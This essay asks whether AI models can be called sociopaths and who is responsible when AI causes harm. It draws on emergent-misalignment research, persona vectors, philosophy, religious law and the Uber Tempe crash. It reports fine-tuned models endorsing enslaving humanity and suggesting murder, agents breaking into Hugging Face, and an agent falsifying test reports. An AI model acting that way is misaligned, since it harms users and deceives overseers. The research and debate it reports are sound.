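In a 2025 preprint that *Nature* published in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on a small set of examples. The examples showed an assistant answering requests for code with insecure code, without mentioning the flaws, and had nothing to do with personality. The altered model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary (2026). It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a chosen set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. It said that AI should enslave humanity, and it suggested that a user who was tired of her husband have him killed.

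Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. In a control relevant to the talk of malice, they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it to teach a computer security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the misalignment, and it mattered whether the examples showed an assistant harming someone who trusted it.

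A possible explanation is that the training strengthens a character the model could already imitate. Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, developed a way to measure such characters in 2025. They instructed a model to be evil, then instructed it not to be, and recorded its internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing text) as it answered the same questions. The "persona vector" for evil is the difference between the two averages:

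v = mean activation when evil − mean activation when not evil

Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model runs makes its answers more malicious, and subtracting it makes them less so. Measuring how far the activations already point along v gives a warning that the trait is active. The researchers also found vectors for flattery and for making things up, and could use them to identify training data likely to shift a model's character. However, "evil" here means wanting to hurt people, which differs from the indifference to others' suffering that distinguishes psychopathy.

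Later work suggests that the effect is easy to produce but uneven. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews experiments in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports produced it in three other families of models. A single rank-1 adapter, about the smallest change that fine-tuning can make to a network, was enough. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. A model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training helped them predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards.

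The damage is also partly reversible. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after training on risky financial data, up from 0%. Adding a vector for honesty, taken from the undamaged model, lowered the rate to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another.

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, deliberately tried to produce psychopathic models. They first gave 318 people the Short Dark Triad, an empathy questionnaire, moral dilemmas and games that rewarded lying or risk. Then they fine-tuned seven models on other personality questionnaires, with every item answered as an extreme Machiavellian, narcissist or psychopath would. The Machiavellian training set had only 36 items. Including combined "dark" versions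 and opposite "light" ones, they made 56 altered models.

The models trained to be psychopathic scored 3.58 for psychopathy on the five-point scale, compared with 2.16 for unaltered models, on a test that shared no items with the training. They also endorsed harmful acts in 50.2% of the dilemmas where both duty and good consequences count against the act, up from 22.3%.

Lulla and colleagues conclude that the models closely mirror antisocial people, but their results support a weaker claim. All the dark models, including those trained as psychopaths, scored highest on Machiavellianism, so the training produced general nastiness more clearly than it produced a particular type. The comparison with humans is also loose. Among the people, neither the dilemmas nor the lying game helped to predict psychopathy once the analysis controlled for empathy, age and gender, yet the "psychopathic" models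 changed markedly on both. The researchers acknowledge that the training left the models with limited general usefulness. The models also answered only with a number or a choice between two options, so the study does not show how they would behave in a long conversation or a real task.

### Blaming someone who cannot grasp moral reasons

Even if the label fits the model that recommended killing the husband, it is unclear whether anyone could blame the model, because philosophers disagree about whether human psychopaths are to blame for what they do. Psychopaths understand their actions, can plan them, and may know that other people call them wrong. But they seem to lack any sense that another person's suffering is a reason to stop.

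Neil Levy thinks psychopaths are excused from blame. According to *Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021), he argues that they are not full moral agents because they do not respond to moral reasons as moral reasons and are not responsible for being that way. Levy relies on experiments in which psychopathic offenders failed to distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Most people think hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. A 2012 study by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues has since weakened this evidence. It found that offenders with high psychopathy scores could draw the distinction about as well as others when told how many of the acts were moral wrongs.

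A language model can usually draw this distinction too, at least in words. But Levy asks whether the distinction matters to the agent. Sorting examples correctly, which a chatbot can do better than his psychopaths, is not enough. If the altered GPT-4o could still explain why murder is wrong and recommended it anyway, it would fail his test in much the way a psychopath does. It would also meet his other condition for an excuse, since it did not choose its training data.

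Matthew Talbert disagrees with Levy. He argues that a psychopath who sees that an act will hurt someone, and does not count this as a reason against it, shows contempt for the victim. The victim can fairly resent that contempt whether or not the psychopath could have seen things differently. This makes it easier to justify blaming people, and it removes one defence of machines, that they cannot feel empathy. However, his argument requires an agent that judges other people's interests not to matter. A sentence recommending murder does not establish that a model made any such judgment, because the model may have been continuing the kind of text in which villains give advice.

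Gary Watson thinks a psychopath's cruelty is really the psychopath's own, so we can attribute it to him and call him cruel. But he thinks we cannot hold the psychopath accountable, because he is unable to take part in the exchange of moral demands and replies. Of the three views, this one is the most useful for models, since it lets us criticize a model's character without having to hold the model accountable. Still, it is doubtful that the altered GPT-4o had a character of its own. It acquired the habit of giving misaligned answers from a set of coding examples. That origin alone is not a problem for a compatibilist, since human character has causes too. The more serious difficulty is that it gave misaligned answers to only one question in five, so most of its answers did not display the supposed character at all.

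### Emotionless robots and moral zombies

Before chatbots were common, some philosophers expected a psychopathic machine to follow rules strictly. Mark Coeckelbergh argued in 2010 that morality depends on emotion and that robots have no consciousness, mental states or feelings. A robot could at most obey moral rules without caring about anything, and he called such robots "psychopathic" and dangerous, especially if armies used them. He suggested building robots that learn to appear to have emotions, because people can't observe each other's feelings directly and also rely on appearances when they judge one another.

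Present chatbots are almost the reverse of the machine Coeckelbergh feared. Nobody wrote them a complete list of moral rules, and they readily produce the language of sympathy and regret. But Hare's checklist for psychopathy includes glib charm, and a person who feels no remorse is more dangerous if they have learned to display it. Coeckelbergh could answer that people who convincingly express a feeling usually have it. This is a fair reason to trust appearances in people, because their emotions and expressions developed together, but a poor reason to trust them in a system that learned the expressions from text. According to Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, researchers at the University of Southern California propose going deeper than appearance and think a machine may need a sense of its own vulnerability.

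Carissa Véliz would count neither machine as a moral agent. Her argument adapts the philosophical zombie, an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and betray its friends as people do, with no guilt or compassion. Véliz argues that it could not be a moral agent:

1. Acting for moral reasons requires understanding what it is to hurt or benefit someone.
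2. Understanding this requires having felt pain and pleasure oneself.
3. Algorithms feel nothing, so they cannot act for moral reasons.

Véliz gives the example of a robot that offers to carry a woman's heavy shopping. The woman's aching arms are a reason for a human passer-by to help, because the passer-by knows what aching arms are like. Véliz says they are only part of an instruction for the robot.

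Psychopaths look like a problem for her view, because they can feel pain and yet fail to understand morality. She replies that sentience is necessary but not sufficient, and that one may also need emotions such as guilt and compassion, which require sentience. She adds that psychopaths who tolerate pain better tend to be more callous.

The second step is the weakest. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, and nobody concludes that they are incapable of decency. Véliz can reply that they know other kinds of suffering, since she requires only some acquaintance with pleasure and pain. But she still has to show that a being that experiences nothing could not learn from others why suffering matters, and functionalists dispute this. Semler, for example, holds that moral agency does not require consciousness.

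Véliz also wrote in 2021 that no one can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it. This distinction between algorithms and people is less clear now. Users change what chatbots do by giving them reasons in ordinary English, and in Betley's experiment a model learned something different from the same code when the code's stated purpose was teaching a class. Neither fact shows that a model cares about the reason.

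If Véliz is right that algorithms are tools, calling a model a "sociopath" overstates what it is, because a sociopath is a sentient being with a damaged or missing moral sense. She also fears that, in practice, treating algorithms as agents lets the people who designed, commissioned and supervised them escape blame.

### Whether a model lacks anything

An older argument reaches a similar conclusion without a theory of consciousness. Aristotle distinguished not having something from being deprived of it. A stone cannot see, but it isn't blind, because blindness is the lack of sight in a creature that should have it. By the same reasoning, a crocodile that eats a swimmer is not a sociopath, because crocodiles do not normally sympathise with swimmers. A human who feels nothing for his victims is different, because he lacks something that belongs to a normal human life. If there is no such norm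 for language models, a model can be without empathy and still not be a sociopath.

One can object that artefacts have norms too, even though those norms don't come from nature. A car without brakes is defective, and a chatbot sold as a companion for grieving people ought to recognise grief and respond to it gently. This is a good objection, but the chatbot's norm comes from what the company promised, and meeting it takes a reliable way of responding, which may not require feeling anything. If the chatbot mocks bereaved people, it is a bad product, and complaints about it should go to the seller.

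A norm might also come from the model's own earlier state. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to Betley's questions before the training and many afterwards, so the altered model had lost something and can reasonably be called "impaired". This reasoning applies only to models damaged in this way and does not support Graziano's claim about all machines without consciousness.

Aristotle's distinction applies to only some of the clinical terms. It counts against calling a model callous or remorseless in the clinical sense, because those words imply that the model lacks something it should have. But lying and manipulation are things a system does, and it can do them without any such lack, so it can still be accurate to say that a model lies or manipulates. The argument also doesn't show that a model is safe, since a crocodile is dangerous even though its lack of remorse is not a defect.

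### Expectations the word brings with it

A label is useful if it leads to correct predictions that a plain description would miss, and "sociopath" may meet that test. Someone who knew only that the altered GPT-4o wrote insecure code would not have predicted its remarks about enslaving humanity, but someone who thought it had acquired a bad character might have. Emergent misalignment is a reason to check for other faults whenever a model acquires one, and talk of character makes that advice easy to remember.

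But saying "this model may misbehave in areas unrelated to its training" gives the same warning, and calling the model a sociopath adds several predictions that are probably wrong, including one about its motives. Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, argues that people imagine machines turning on humanity because they credit machines with human emotions and drives. A psychopath is easily bored and looks for excitement, but nothing in these experiments suggests that a model gets bored or wants excitement.

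People also expect a sociopath to remain one. Psychopathy in adults is usually lasting, but a vector halved the Llama model's misalignment without any retraining. Gregory Serapio-García, who led the Cambridge research, also says in *'Personality test' shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, that models "reliably change how they mimic personality depending on the user".

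Calling a model sociopathic is most misleading when it leads people to expect a hidden self. Popular accounts describe psychopaths as cold people behind a pleasant mask, and some researchers write about models in the same way. *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?* describes dark traits "hidden well inside" a positive personality, and Lulla and colleagues speculate that safety training merely suppresses a psychopathic persona. But when they trained "light" models on the same questionnaires with the answers reversed, the average dark score fell from 2.73 to 1.89. If a few dozen answers had uncovered a psychopath beneath the assistant, the reversed answers would by the same logic have uncovered someone unusually kind. A simpler explanation is that a model trained on human writing can imitate both.

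Anyone who questions a model to find its hidden self is likely to find one. Dolan (2026), in *Researchers put ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok on the therapist's couch*, reports on a study that treated chatbots as therapy clients. The chatbots described their training as a chaotic childhood and their safety tuning as punishment by parents. Therapy clients tell this kind of story in the books and transcripts that chatbots learn from.

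## Oxen, forfeited carts and whether a machine can sin

Long before computers, people took action against things that had harmed someone, often without supposing that those things were moral agents. Under Exodus 21:28–32, the community must stone an ox that gores a man or woman to death, and nobody may eat its meat. The owner is not liable unless the ox had a habit of goring and he ignored a warning. In that case he must die too, unless he pays a ransom for his life. If the victim was a slave, the ox's owner owes the slave's master thirty shekels of silver.

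In Exodus, an ox that kills a person is stoned whether or not anyone was careless, while the owner's liability depends on what he knew. Two older Mesopotamian collections, the laws of Eshnunna and of Hammurabi, also make an owner pay if he had been warned, but neither requires killing the ox. Safety alone doesn't explain the stoning, because a few verses later an ox that kills another ox stays alive, though it may be just as dangerous, and the two owners sell it and split the price.

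Perhaps killing a person left a guilt that the community had to remove. In Genesis 9:5, God demands an account for human blood from animals as well as from people. The twelfth-century Jewish philosopher Maimonides thought it absurd to punish an animal. He argued instead that losing the ox and its meat punishes the owner, so that people will watch their animals.

The rabbis of the Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from about 200 CE, required twenty-three judges to try the ox, as in a human capital case. They did not condemn an arena ox that killed someone, because the verse concerns an ox that gores, not one that people goad into it. The same distinction would separate an AI agent that attacks a network on a user's instructions from one that does so unprompted while finishing a harmless task. The rabbis also debated when an ox counted as "forewarned". Rabbi Judah required testimony that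 it had gored on three days. Rabbi Meir thought it lost this status once children could pet it without harm. The rabbis could judge whether an ox had a stable disposition to gore, and revise that judgment when its behaviour changed, without thinking the ox wicked.

### Carts, locomotives and pigs

From the Middle Ages until 1846, the English Crown could take any animal or object that had caused a person's death. Lawyers called such a thing a deodand, from the Latin for "to be given to God". A coroner's jury named the object and put a value on it, which the owner usually paid. The money was meant for pious uses, but the king or a local lord often kept it.

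William Blackstone set out the rules in the 1760s. If a man climbed the wheel of a standing cart and fell to his death, the owner lost only the wheel. If a moving cart ran him over, the owner lost the whole cart and its load, because their weight had made the wound worse. The owner's innocence made no difference, so someone whose sword a murderer had used lost the sword. Blackstone observed that jurors often found this harsh and softened it by naming some trifling part of the object as the cause of death.

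Railway accidents made deodands expensive. On Christmas Eve 1841 a Great Western train ran into a landslip in Sonning Cutting, near Reading, and eight passengers died at the scene. The jury set a deodand of £1,000 on the train. By then juries were using deodands to punish companies they considered careless, but the money did not help the bereaved, and the common law gave families no claim for a relative's death. In 1846 Parliament abolished deodands and, in a separate Act, allowed families to sue whoever had caused a death by a wrongful act or neglect.

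European courts also tried animals. At Savigny in Burgundy in 1457, a court sentenced a sow to hang for killing a five-year-old boy. It had no proof against her six bloodstained piglets and offered to return them to their owner if he would vouch for their future conduct, but he declined. Most popular accounts of such trials rely on a collection E. P. Evans published in 1906, parts of which historians now distrust. For example, the story that an executioner at Falaise dressed a sow in human clothes in 1386 rests on much later descriptions. Historians also disagree about what the trials were for. The trials are not clear evidence that medieval people thought pigs were morally responsible, because the thirteenth-century jurist Philippe de Beaumanoir objected to such executions on the ground that beasts do not know good from evil.

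If the purpose of these practices was expiation, it did not matter what the ox or the cart understood, since the act was addressed to God or to the community. A company that publicly deleted a model after a death might achieve something similar. The thirty shekels compensated someone who had suffered a loss, but the deodand took money from the owner and gave the victim's family nothing. The practices worked better as pressure on owners, at least when the loss was large and the owner could have prevented the death. An owner whose ox was killed lost the animal, but a developer that deletes one copy of a model may have thousands more, so the loss that Maimonides counted on to make owners careful might not have that effect on the developer.

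### Dogs, foxes and wolves

In 2026 three scholars at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, proposed sorting AI systems roughly as medieval English law sorted animals. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes their "canine agentic framework", which sorts systems by how much risk they pose and whether a person or organisation can be held accountable for them. The medieval categories managed risk and assigned responsibility without judging the animals morally, and the Harvard categories are meant to do the same for AI systems.

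A low-risk system with a clear owner is classed as a Pomeranian. One example is New York City's MyCity chatbot, which told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips and serve cheese a rat had nibbled. Nobody at City Hall wrote those answers, but under this scheme the city must correct them and compensate anyone they harm. A system that ranks patients in an emergency room is a pit bull, which needs closer regulation but still has an owner who can be liable. Foxes are low-risk systems that no one controls, such as an open model that thousands of developers have copied and altered. Liability for them is diffuse, though a creator who knowingly released a malicious model could be liable. Wolves are dangerous systems with no accountable keeper, named after animals that medieval communities hunted down.

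One advantage of the proposal is that a court could apply it without deciding whether a program has beliefs. It also resembles the older rule about the warned owner, since a pit bull's keeper has notice of the danger. The proposal is weakest where it compares an AI agent to a wolf, because no one makes a wolf and someone trained and launched every AI agent. Farrar offers the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 as a version of the wolf scenario. Yet a known company had built and was running them, so by the framework's own tests they look more like a pit bull that got loose. If the law treated a pit bull as a wolf once its owner lost control, a developer could escape liability by being careless. To prevent this, the rule would have to attach liability to whoever last had control and let it go.

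### Tools in the Vatican's account

Catholic teaching reaches a similar conclusion about liability but starts from what a person is. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note from its departments for doctrine and for culture, holds that only the human, not the machine, is "truly a moral agent", someone who exercises freedom in decisions and accepts their consequences. It quotes Pope Francis as saying that a machine makes a "technical choice" based on defined criteria or statistical inference, whereas people can also decide in their hearts.

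Responsibility therefore begins with those who develop, produce, manage and oversee a system, and users share it. People who rely on AI to do a task are, in the Vatican's words, "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated". The note acknowledges that neural networks can make it hard to work out who is responsible for a bad result, and asks for accountability at every stage. That demand does little to solve the problem, because even if only humans can be responsible, there may be cases in which no human met the conditions for fault. It makes most sense as an instruction to assign duties, including who will check what, before the system runs.

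The Vatican also complains that practitioners' language "tends to anthropomorphize AI" and blurs the line between human and machine, yet the same note describes AI as "achieving goals, or making decisions". This can be consistent, because one can use the language of agency for a tool while denying that it is a moral agent. But the note's wording suggests that this language is hard to avoid, even for people who object to it.

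Leo XIV (2026) put more weight on experience in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) dated 15 May. He wrote that so-called artificial intelligences have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, do not mature through relationships, and do not know from within what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. His claims about bodies and feelings are close to Véliz's argument that moral understanding requires sentience, but Leo also thinks a person learns responsibility by living with others.

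On 30 October he returned to the subject before AI researchers and experts. Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, called machines instruments and not persons, and warned that giving them rights or legal personality could obscure human responsibility and leave injured people facing "an entity without a face". This warning concerns the effects of a legal status, so it could be right even if he is wrong about what machines experience. Someone who suspects that a model is conscious might still want a bereaved family to be able to sue a company. He asked for independent oversight, so that people can examine and challenge decisions about AI, and for what the Associated Press, in *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026), translated as "appropriate remedies for any harm caused".

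### Knowledge and consent

None of these Vatican passages uses the word "sin" for a machine, and on the classical account it would not apply. According to the Catechism of the Catholic Church, a sin is mortal only if the matter is grave and the sinner knows the act is wrong and deliberately consents to it. Knowledge and consent matter because a sin is a refusal of God's law, and nobody can refuse a law without knowing of it and choosing to act against it. Theologians therefore distinguish a formal sin from a material one, in which a person does wrong through ignorance that is not their fault and so incurs no guilt.

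Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, considered a case nearer to machines when he asked whether animals act voluntarily, and he answered that they do so imperfectly. A dog perceives a hare and runs after it, but it can't consider the hare as a goal or deliberate about how to reach it. Praise and blame apply only to perfectly voluntary action, which requires reason. So the chase is the dog's own act in a limited sense, but the dog is not at fault. Watson makes a similar distinction about the psychopath, though he credits the psychopath with much more than Aquinas credits the dog.

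A modern AI agent is hard to place in this scheme. It writes out a goal, compares ways of reaching it and picks one, which looks more like deliberation than anything a dog does. A functionalist might say that if these steps control what the agent does next, the agent has some of what Aquinas required. Aquinas would probably reply that the will is a desire for the good as reason grasps it, and that a written list of options is no evidence of such a desire. This reply is strong against anyone who relies only on what the agent writes, but it is weaker as a proof that no machine could ever have a will, because it depends on his view that reason and will are powers of an immaterial soul.

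Even people who believe in souls disagree about whether a machine could have one. In 1950, Alan Turing considered the objection that God gives immortal souls to human beings but not to machines. He answered that this would limit God's power, since God could presumably give a soul to a machine, just as he gives one to each child. Turing did not find theological arguments impressive and offered this one mainly to show that the objection fails on its own terms. The argument shows at most that a machine could have a soul, not that any machine has one or how anyone would find out.

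Many Protestants reach the Vatican's conclusion by appealing to divine judgment. A 2019 statement of principles on AI, organised by the Southern Baptist Convention's Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission, denies that people can hand their moral accountability to any AI "that will ever be created". It says God will judge only human beings, for their own actions and for those of the tools they make. The part about tools goes further than most secular law, because it makes people answer for what their tools do without mentioning whether they could have foreseen it.

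In classical Islamic law, moral obligation (*taklif*) falls on people who are adult and of sound mind. According to one hadith, a report of the Prophet Muhammad's words, the pen that records deeds passes over the sleeper, the child and the insane. A machine that lacks reason in the relevant sense would also fall outside obligation. But another hadith describes a hornless sheep retaliating against a horned one on the Day of Judgment, which seems to hold an animal to account. The thirteenth-century commentator al-Nawawi explained that the horned sheep had no obligation to break, and that the retaliation only evens things up between the two animals. Like the stoning of the ox, it sets something right without implying that the animal is guilty.

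### The golem and its maker

Jewish writers often compare AI to the golem, a humanlike creature that a learned person makes from clay. In the Talmud, the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no answer, and tells him to return to dust. Around 1700 Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi asked whether such a creature could count towards the ten men needed for public prayer. He decided it could not, and took Zeira's act as evidence that destroying it is not murder. According to The New Atlantis' *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice*, golems have only a small role even in Jewish mysticism, so the comparison's popularity today is little evidence of its weight in the tradition.

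In later folklore, the golem became a servant who follows orders too literally. Aish's *AI and the Golem* compares it to the imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and turns the whole planet into them, and concludes that "raw obedience becomes destructive". If this picture is right, the fault lies with whoever gave the careless order. It doesn't fit every failure, though, since an agent that falsifies a test report has not followed its instructions too closely.

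Berkovic, writing about Jewish values and AI, places responsibility "entirely" on human developers, because AI lacks the free will that Judaism requires for moral agency. Nevins was more tentative in *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (2019), a ruling that a committee of rabbis approved by 18 votes to none. He asked whether Jews are liable when a machine works for them on the Sabbath, and whether anyone could treat an artificial agent as a person. He described a transition from "mere tools to (perhaps) ethical agents", but accepted that the machines of 2019 could not be full moral agents. Some object that nobody understands the inner workings of a neural network, but he thought this a weak objection, since people understand one another without following one another's neurology.

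In a 2023 article, Mois Navon, an Orthodox rabbi and former computer engineer, uses the golem stories to ask whether people should create robots with human-level consciousness at all, according to AI and Faith's *A Review of Making Man in Our Image, A Jewish Perspective*. In *Ethics & AI*, he also maintains that, whatever tests for consciousness people devise, "only God knows if one has a soul". His questions are largely about what people may do to such a being, and one can answer them without deciding what the being could be guilty of.

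### A maker who foresees

Medieval theologians had a version of the developer's problem. If God made human beings and knew in advance everything they would do, it is hard to see why they deserve blame and he does not. Aquinas answered that the intellect presents possible actions and the will chooses among them, so a person who could have chosen otherwise is responsible for the choice.

The philosopher David Danks and the computer scientist Mike Kirby apply the ideas of intellect and will to a self-driving taxi that hits a pedestrian. On their account, the developers supply the taxi's "intellect", and the taxi exercises a kind of "will" when it selects an action in a situation nobody planned for. They hold that the developers are responsible if the taxi was following an explicit rule they wrote for crosswalks, but that the taxi is responsible if an oddly painted crosswalk led it to do something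 unexpected.

This would reward developers for specifying less, because the fewer rules they wrote, the more of the taxi's behaviour would count as its own. It also takes a conclusion from theology without its supporting premise. Aquinas could hold humans answerable for their sins because he thought they had free will. If the taxi has a will only in this borrowed sense, there is no one to take on the blame removed from the developers.

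The debate is more useful for what it implies about foresight. In the sixth century, Boethius argued that knowing what someone will do does not make them do it, any more than watching a man walk makes him walk. This defence is little help to a developer, who also built the system and could decline to release it. A developer can also be responsible without God's detailed knowledge, just as the owner in Exodus was liable without knowing on which day his ox would gore someone. If tests show that a coding agent falsifies about one report in a hundred, nobody can say which report will be false, but the developer knows enough to owe users a warning or a fix.

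### Anthropic's meetings with religious scholars

By 2026 one AI developer was consulting religious thinkers about what it had made. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026), a reprint of Elizabeth Dias's *New York Times* report of 29 September, describes private meetings that began the previous autumn. Anthropic flew in dozens of scholars and had many of them sign nondisclosure agreements. Christopher Olah, the co-founder who led the effort, wanted to learn how centuries of moral teaching might shape the company's Claude models and to raise the possibility that the models were conscious. Dias interviewed Olah and 20 of the thinkers involved. Many had arrived sceptical and left willing to take the question of consciousness seriously, and at least a few were converted.

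Navon sat next to Olah at a dinner in April and realised, "They're relating to it like a conscious being." It seemed to him that Olah's team thought Claude had moral status equal to a person's. Anthropic's staff did not all agree. beSpacific's *Anthropic Asks Christian Leaders for Help Steering Claude's Spiritual Development* quotes the *Washington Post*, in which a participant in an earlier meeting with Christians said that some staff did not want to rule out that they were creating a creature to whom they owed a moral duty, while others found that framework unhelpful.

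Olah's public claims were more careful. At the launch of the encyclical on 25 May, Olah (2026) told his Vatican audience that his team had found internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", but added, "I don't know what that means". According to Hale (2026), the *New York Times* also reported that Olah had proposed withdrawing from the event because of what the encyclical said about machine consciousness, and that two participants described his team lobbying the pope's advisers afterwards.

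Critics also distrusted the setting. The theologian David Decosimo, whom Hale quotes, objected that Anthropic had courted religious leaders under nondisclosure agreements while "wining & dining them to the max". Beliefnet (2026) reports that some of the Christians at the earlier meeting had at first wondered whether the company was looking for political allies. These are reasons to be cautious about the converts' testimony, since outsiders could not check the unpublished research the converts had seen. But participants also described more ordinary motives. Brian Green, a technology ethicist who took part, told Scientific American (*The pope is warning about AI*) that the technology's power was "kind of outstripping their in-house wisdom".

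Mattingly (2026), in *Crossroads*, noticed that the word "sin" was missing from the *Times* story. He asked whether Claude has free will if it has a claim to dignity, and what happens if it deliberately does something evil. These questions are open, but they don't follow from what Navon heard. A being has moral status if others can wrong it, and moral agency if it can do wrong itself. A newborn baby has only moral status. If Claude suffers when users abuse it, they may owe it better treatment, even if it is as incapable of sin as the ox.

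Olah's other aim is closer to what Mattingly had in mind. According to Dias, Olah reasoned that the world would be safer if the models could be made to "choose goodness". In engineering terms, this means only that the models should reliably behave well, and a breach would be a defect for Anthropic to repair. A religious scholar might take it to imply that the models could also refuse goodness. The states Olah described do not settle which reading is correct, because a state that works like fear or grief is evidence about feeling, while sin also requires knowing that an act is wrong and consenting to it.

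## A death caused by a driverless test car and the responsibility gap

Courts and crash investigators have already dealt with a death in which software was driving, without asking what the software understood. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

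The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates such crashes, reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's records. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence, counting down to the impact:

- 5.6 seconds: the radar detects Herzberg, and the system labels her a vehicle.
- 5.2 to 2.7 seconds: the label, now based on a laser scanner, switches several times between "other" and "vehicle".
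- 2.6 seconds: the label becomes "bicycle". The system predicts that the bicycle will stay still, and then that it will travel along the next lane.
- 1.5 seconds: the label returns to "other", and the system plans to steer around the object.
- 1.2 seconds: the label is "bicycle" again, now in the car's path, and it is too late to steer around it. The system holds off braking for one second.
- 0.2 seconds: the car begins to slow gently and an alarm sounds.
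- 0.02 seconds: Vasquez turns the wheel. The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph.

The wrong labels alone might not have been fatal. But whenever the label changed, the system discarded its record of where the object had been, so it kept treating a woman walking across the road as a new, stationary object. The system's list of possible pedestrian goals also left out crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In an emergency that called for braking harder than 7 m/s², the system waited while it rechecked the hazard and gave the driver time to act, but it did not alert her that it was waiting. At 43 mph, with about 22 metres left, stopping in time would have required braking at more than 8 m/s². If braking within the 7 m/s² limit could not prevent a crash, the system slowed the car gradually instead of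 braking hard to soften the impact, and relied on Vasquez to do the rest.

### The driver and the company

Video from inside the car shows Vasquez looking down for nearly a third of the trip, including about five of the last six seconds, and a streaming service's records show a television programme playing on her phone throughout. Her lawyers later said she was reading work messages on a different phone. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

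Uber had also removed safeguards that might have compensated for an inattentive driver. Volvo builds this model with automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, its braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to under 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. A camera filmed the driver. Supervisors rarely looked at the footage, even though occasional checks had caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones.

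The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. The agency doesn't assign fault or blame when it names a probable cause, and the law bars people from using its reports as evidence in a suit for damages.

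Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme soon afterwards. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it asked Sheila Polk, the attorney for neighbouring Yavapai County, to decide on charges. Polk (2019) replied in a short letter, without giving reasons, that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She returned the case and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

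Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because a crash was only a matter of time once the company put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only".

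### Matthias's argument

Fourteen years before the crash, Andreas Matthias had argued that learning machines would do harm for which nobody was responsible. The argument of *The responsibility gap* (2004) runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and foresee its behaviour.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot control it or foresee its behaviour well enough.
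3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
4. So when such a machine does harm, no one is responsible.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so society would have to face the gap.

The Tempe crash is a poor example of a responsibility gap because Uber could foresee a good deal, though not that a car would hit Herzberg on that particular night. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its drivers met people crossing away from junctions, and the company trained them for this. Machine learning may have produced the wrong labels, but engineers chose the rules that discarded the object's history and delayed the braking, and those rules worked as designed.

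As with the goring ox, negligence usually requires only that the kind of harm was foreseeable. Matthias's argument is stronger for a machine that keeps learning after its release and then does a kind of harm that nobody had reason to expect. Even then, the conclusion that nobody is responsible follows only if everyone else who might be responsible, including managers and regulators, had as little control as the machine's makers.

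### Punishment and the desire for it

Robert Sparrow gives a fuller defence of the claim that the machine cannot be responsible. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. He thinks it would be unfair to blame programmers who had disclosed the risk or could not predict what the aircraft would learn to do. He thinks it would also be unfair to blame a commander for a choice the commander did not control.

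Sparrow argues that the aircraft can't be held responsible either, because a responsible agent must be one that people could appropriately punish, and punishment must make its target suffer. The air force could lock up or destroy the aircraft, but if people then learned that another aircraft had dropped the bomb, nobody would feel that they had seriously wronged the first one. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

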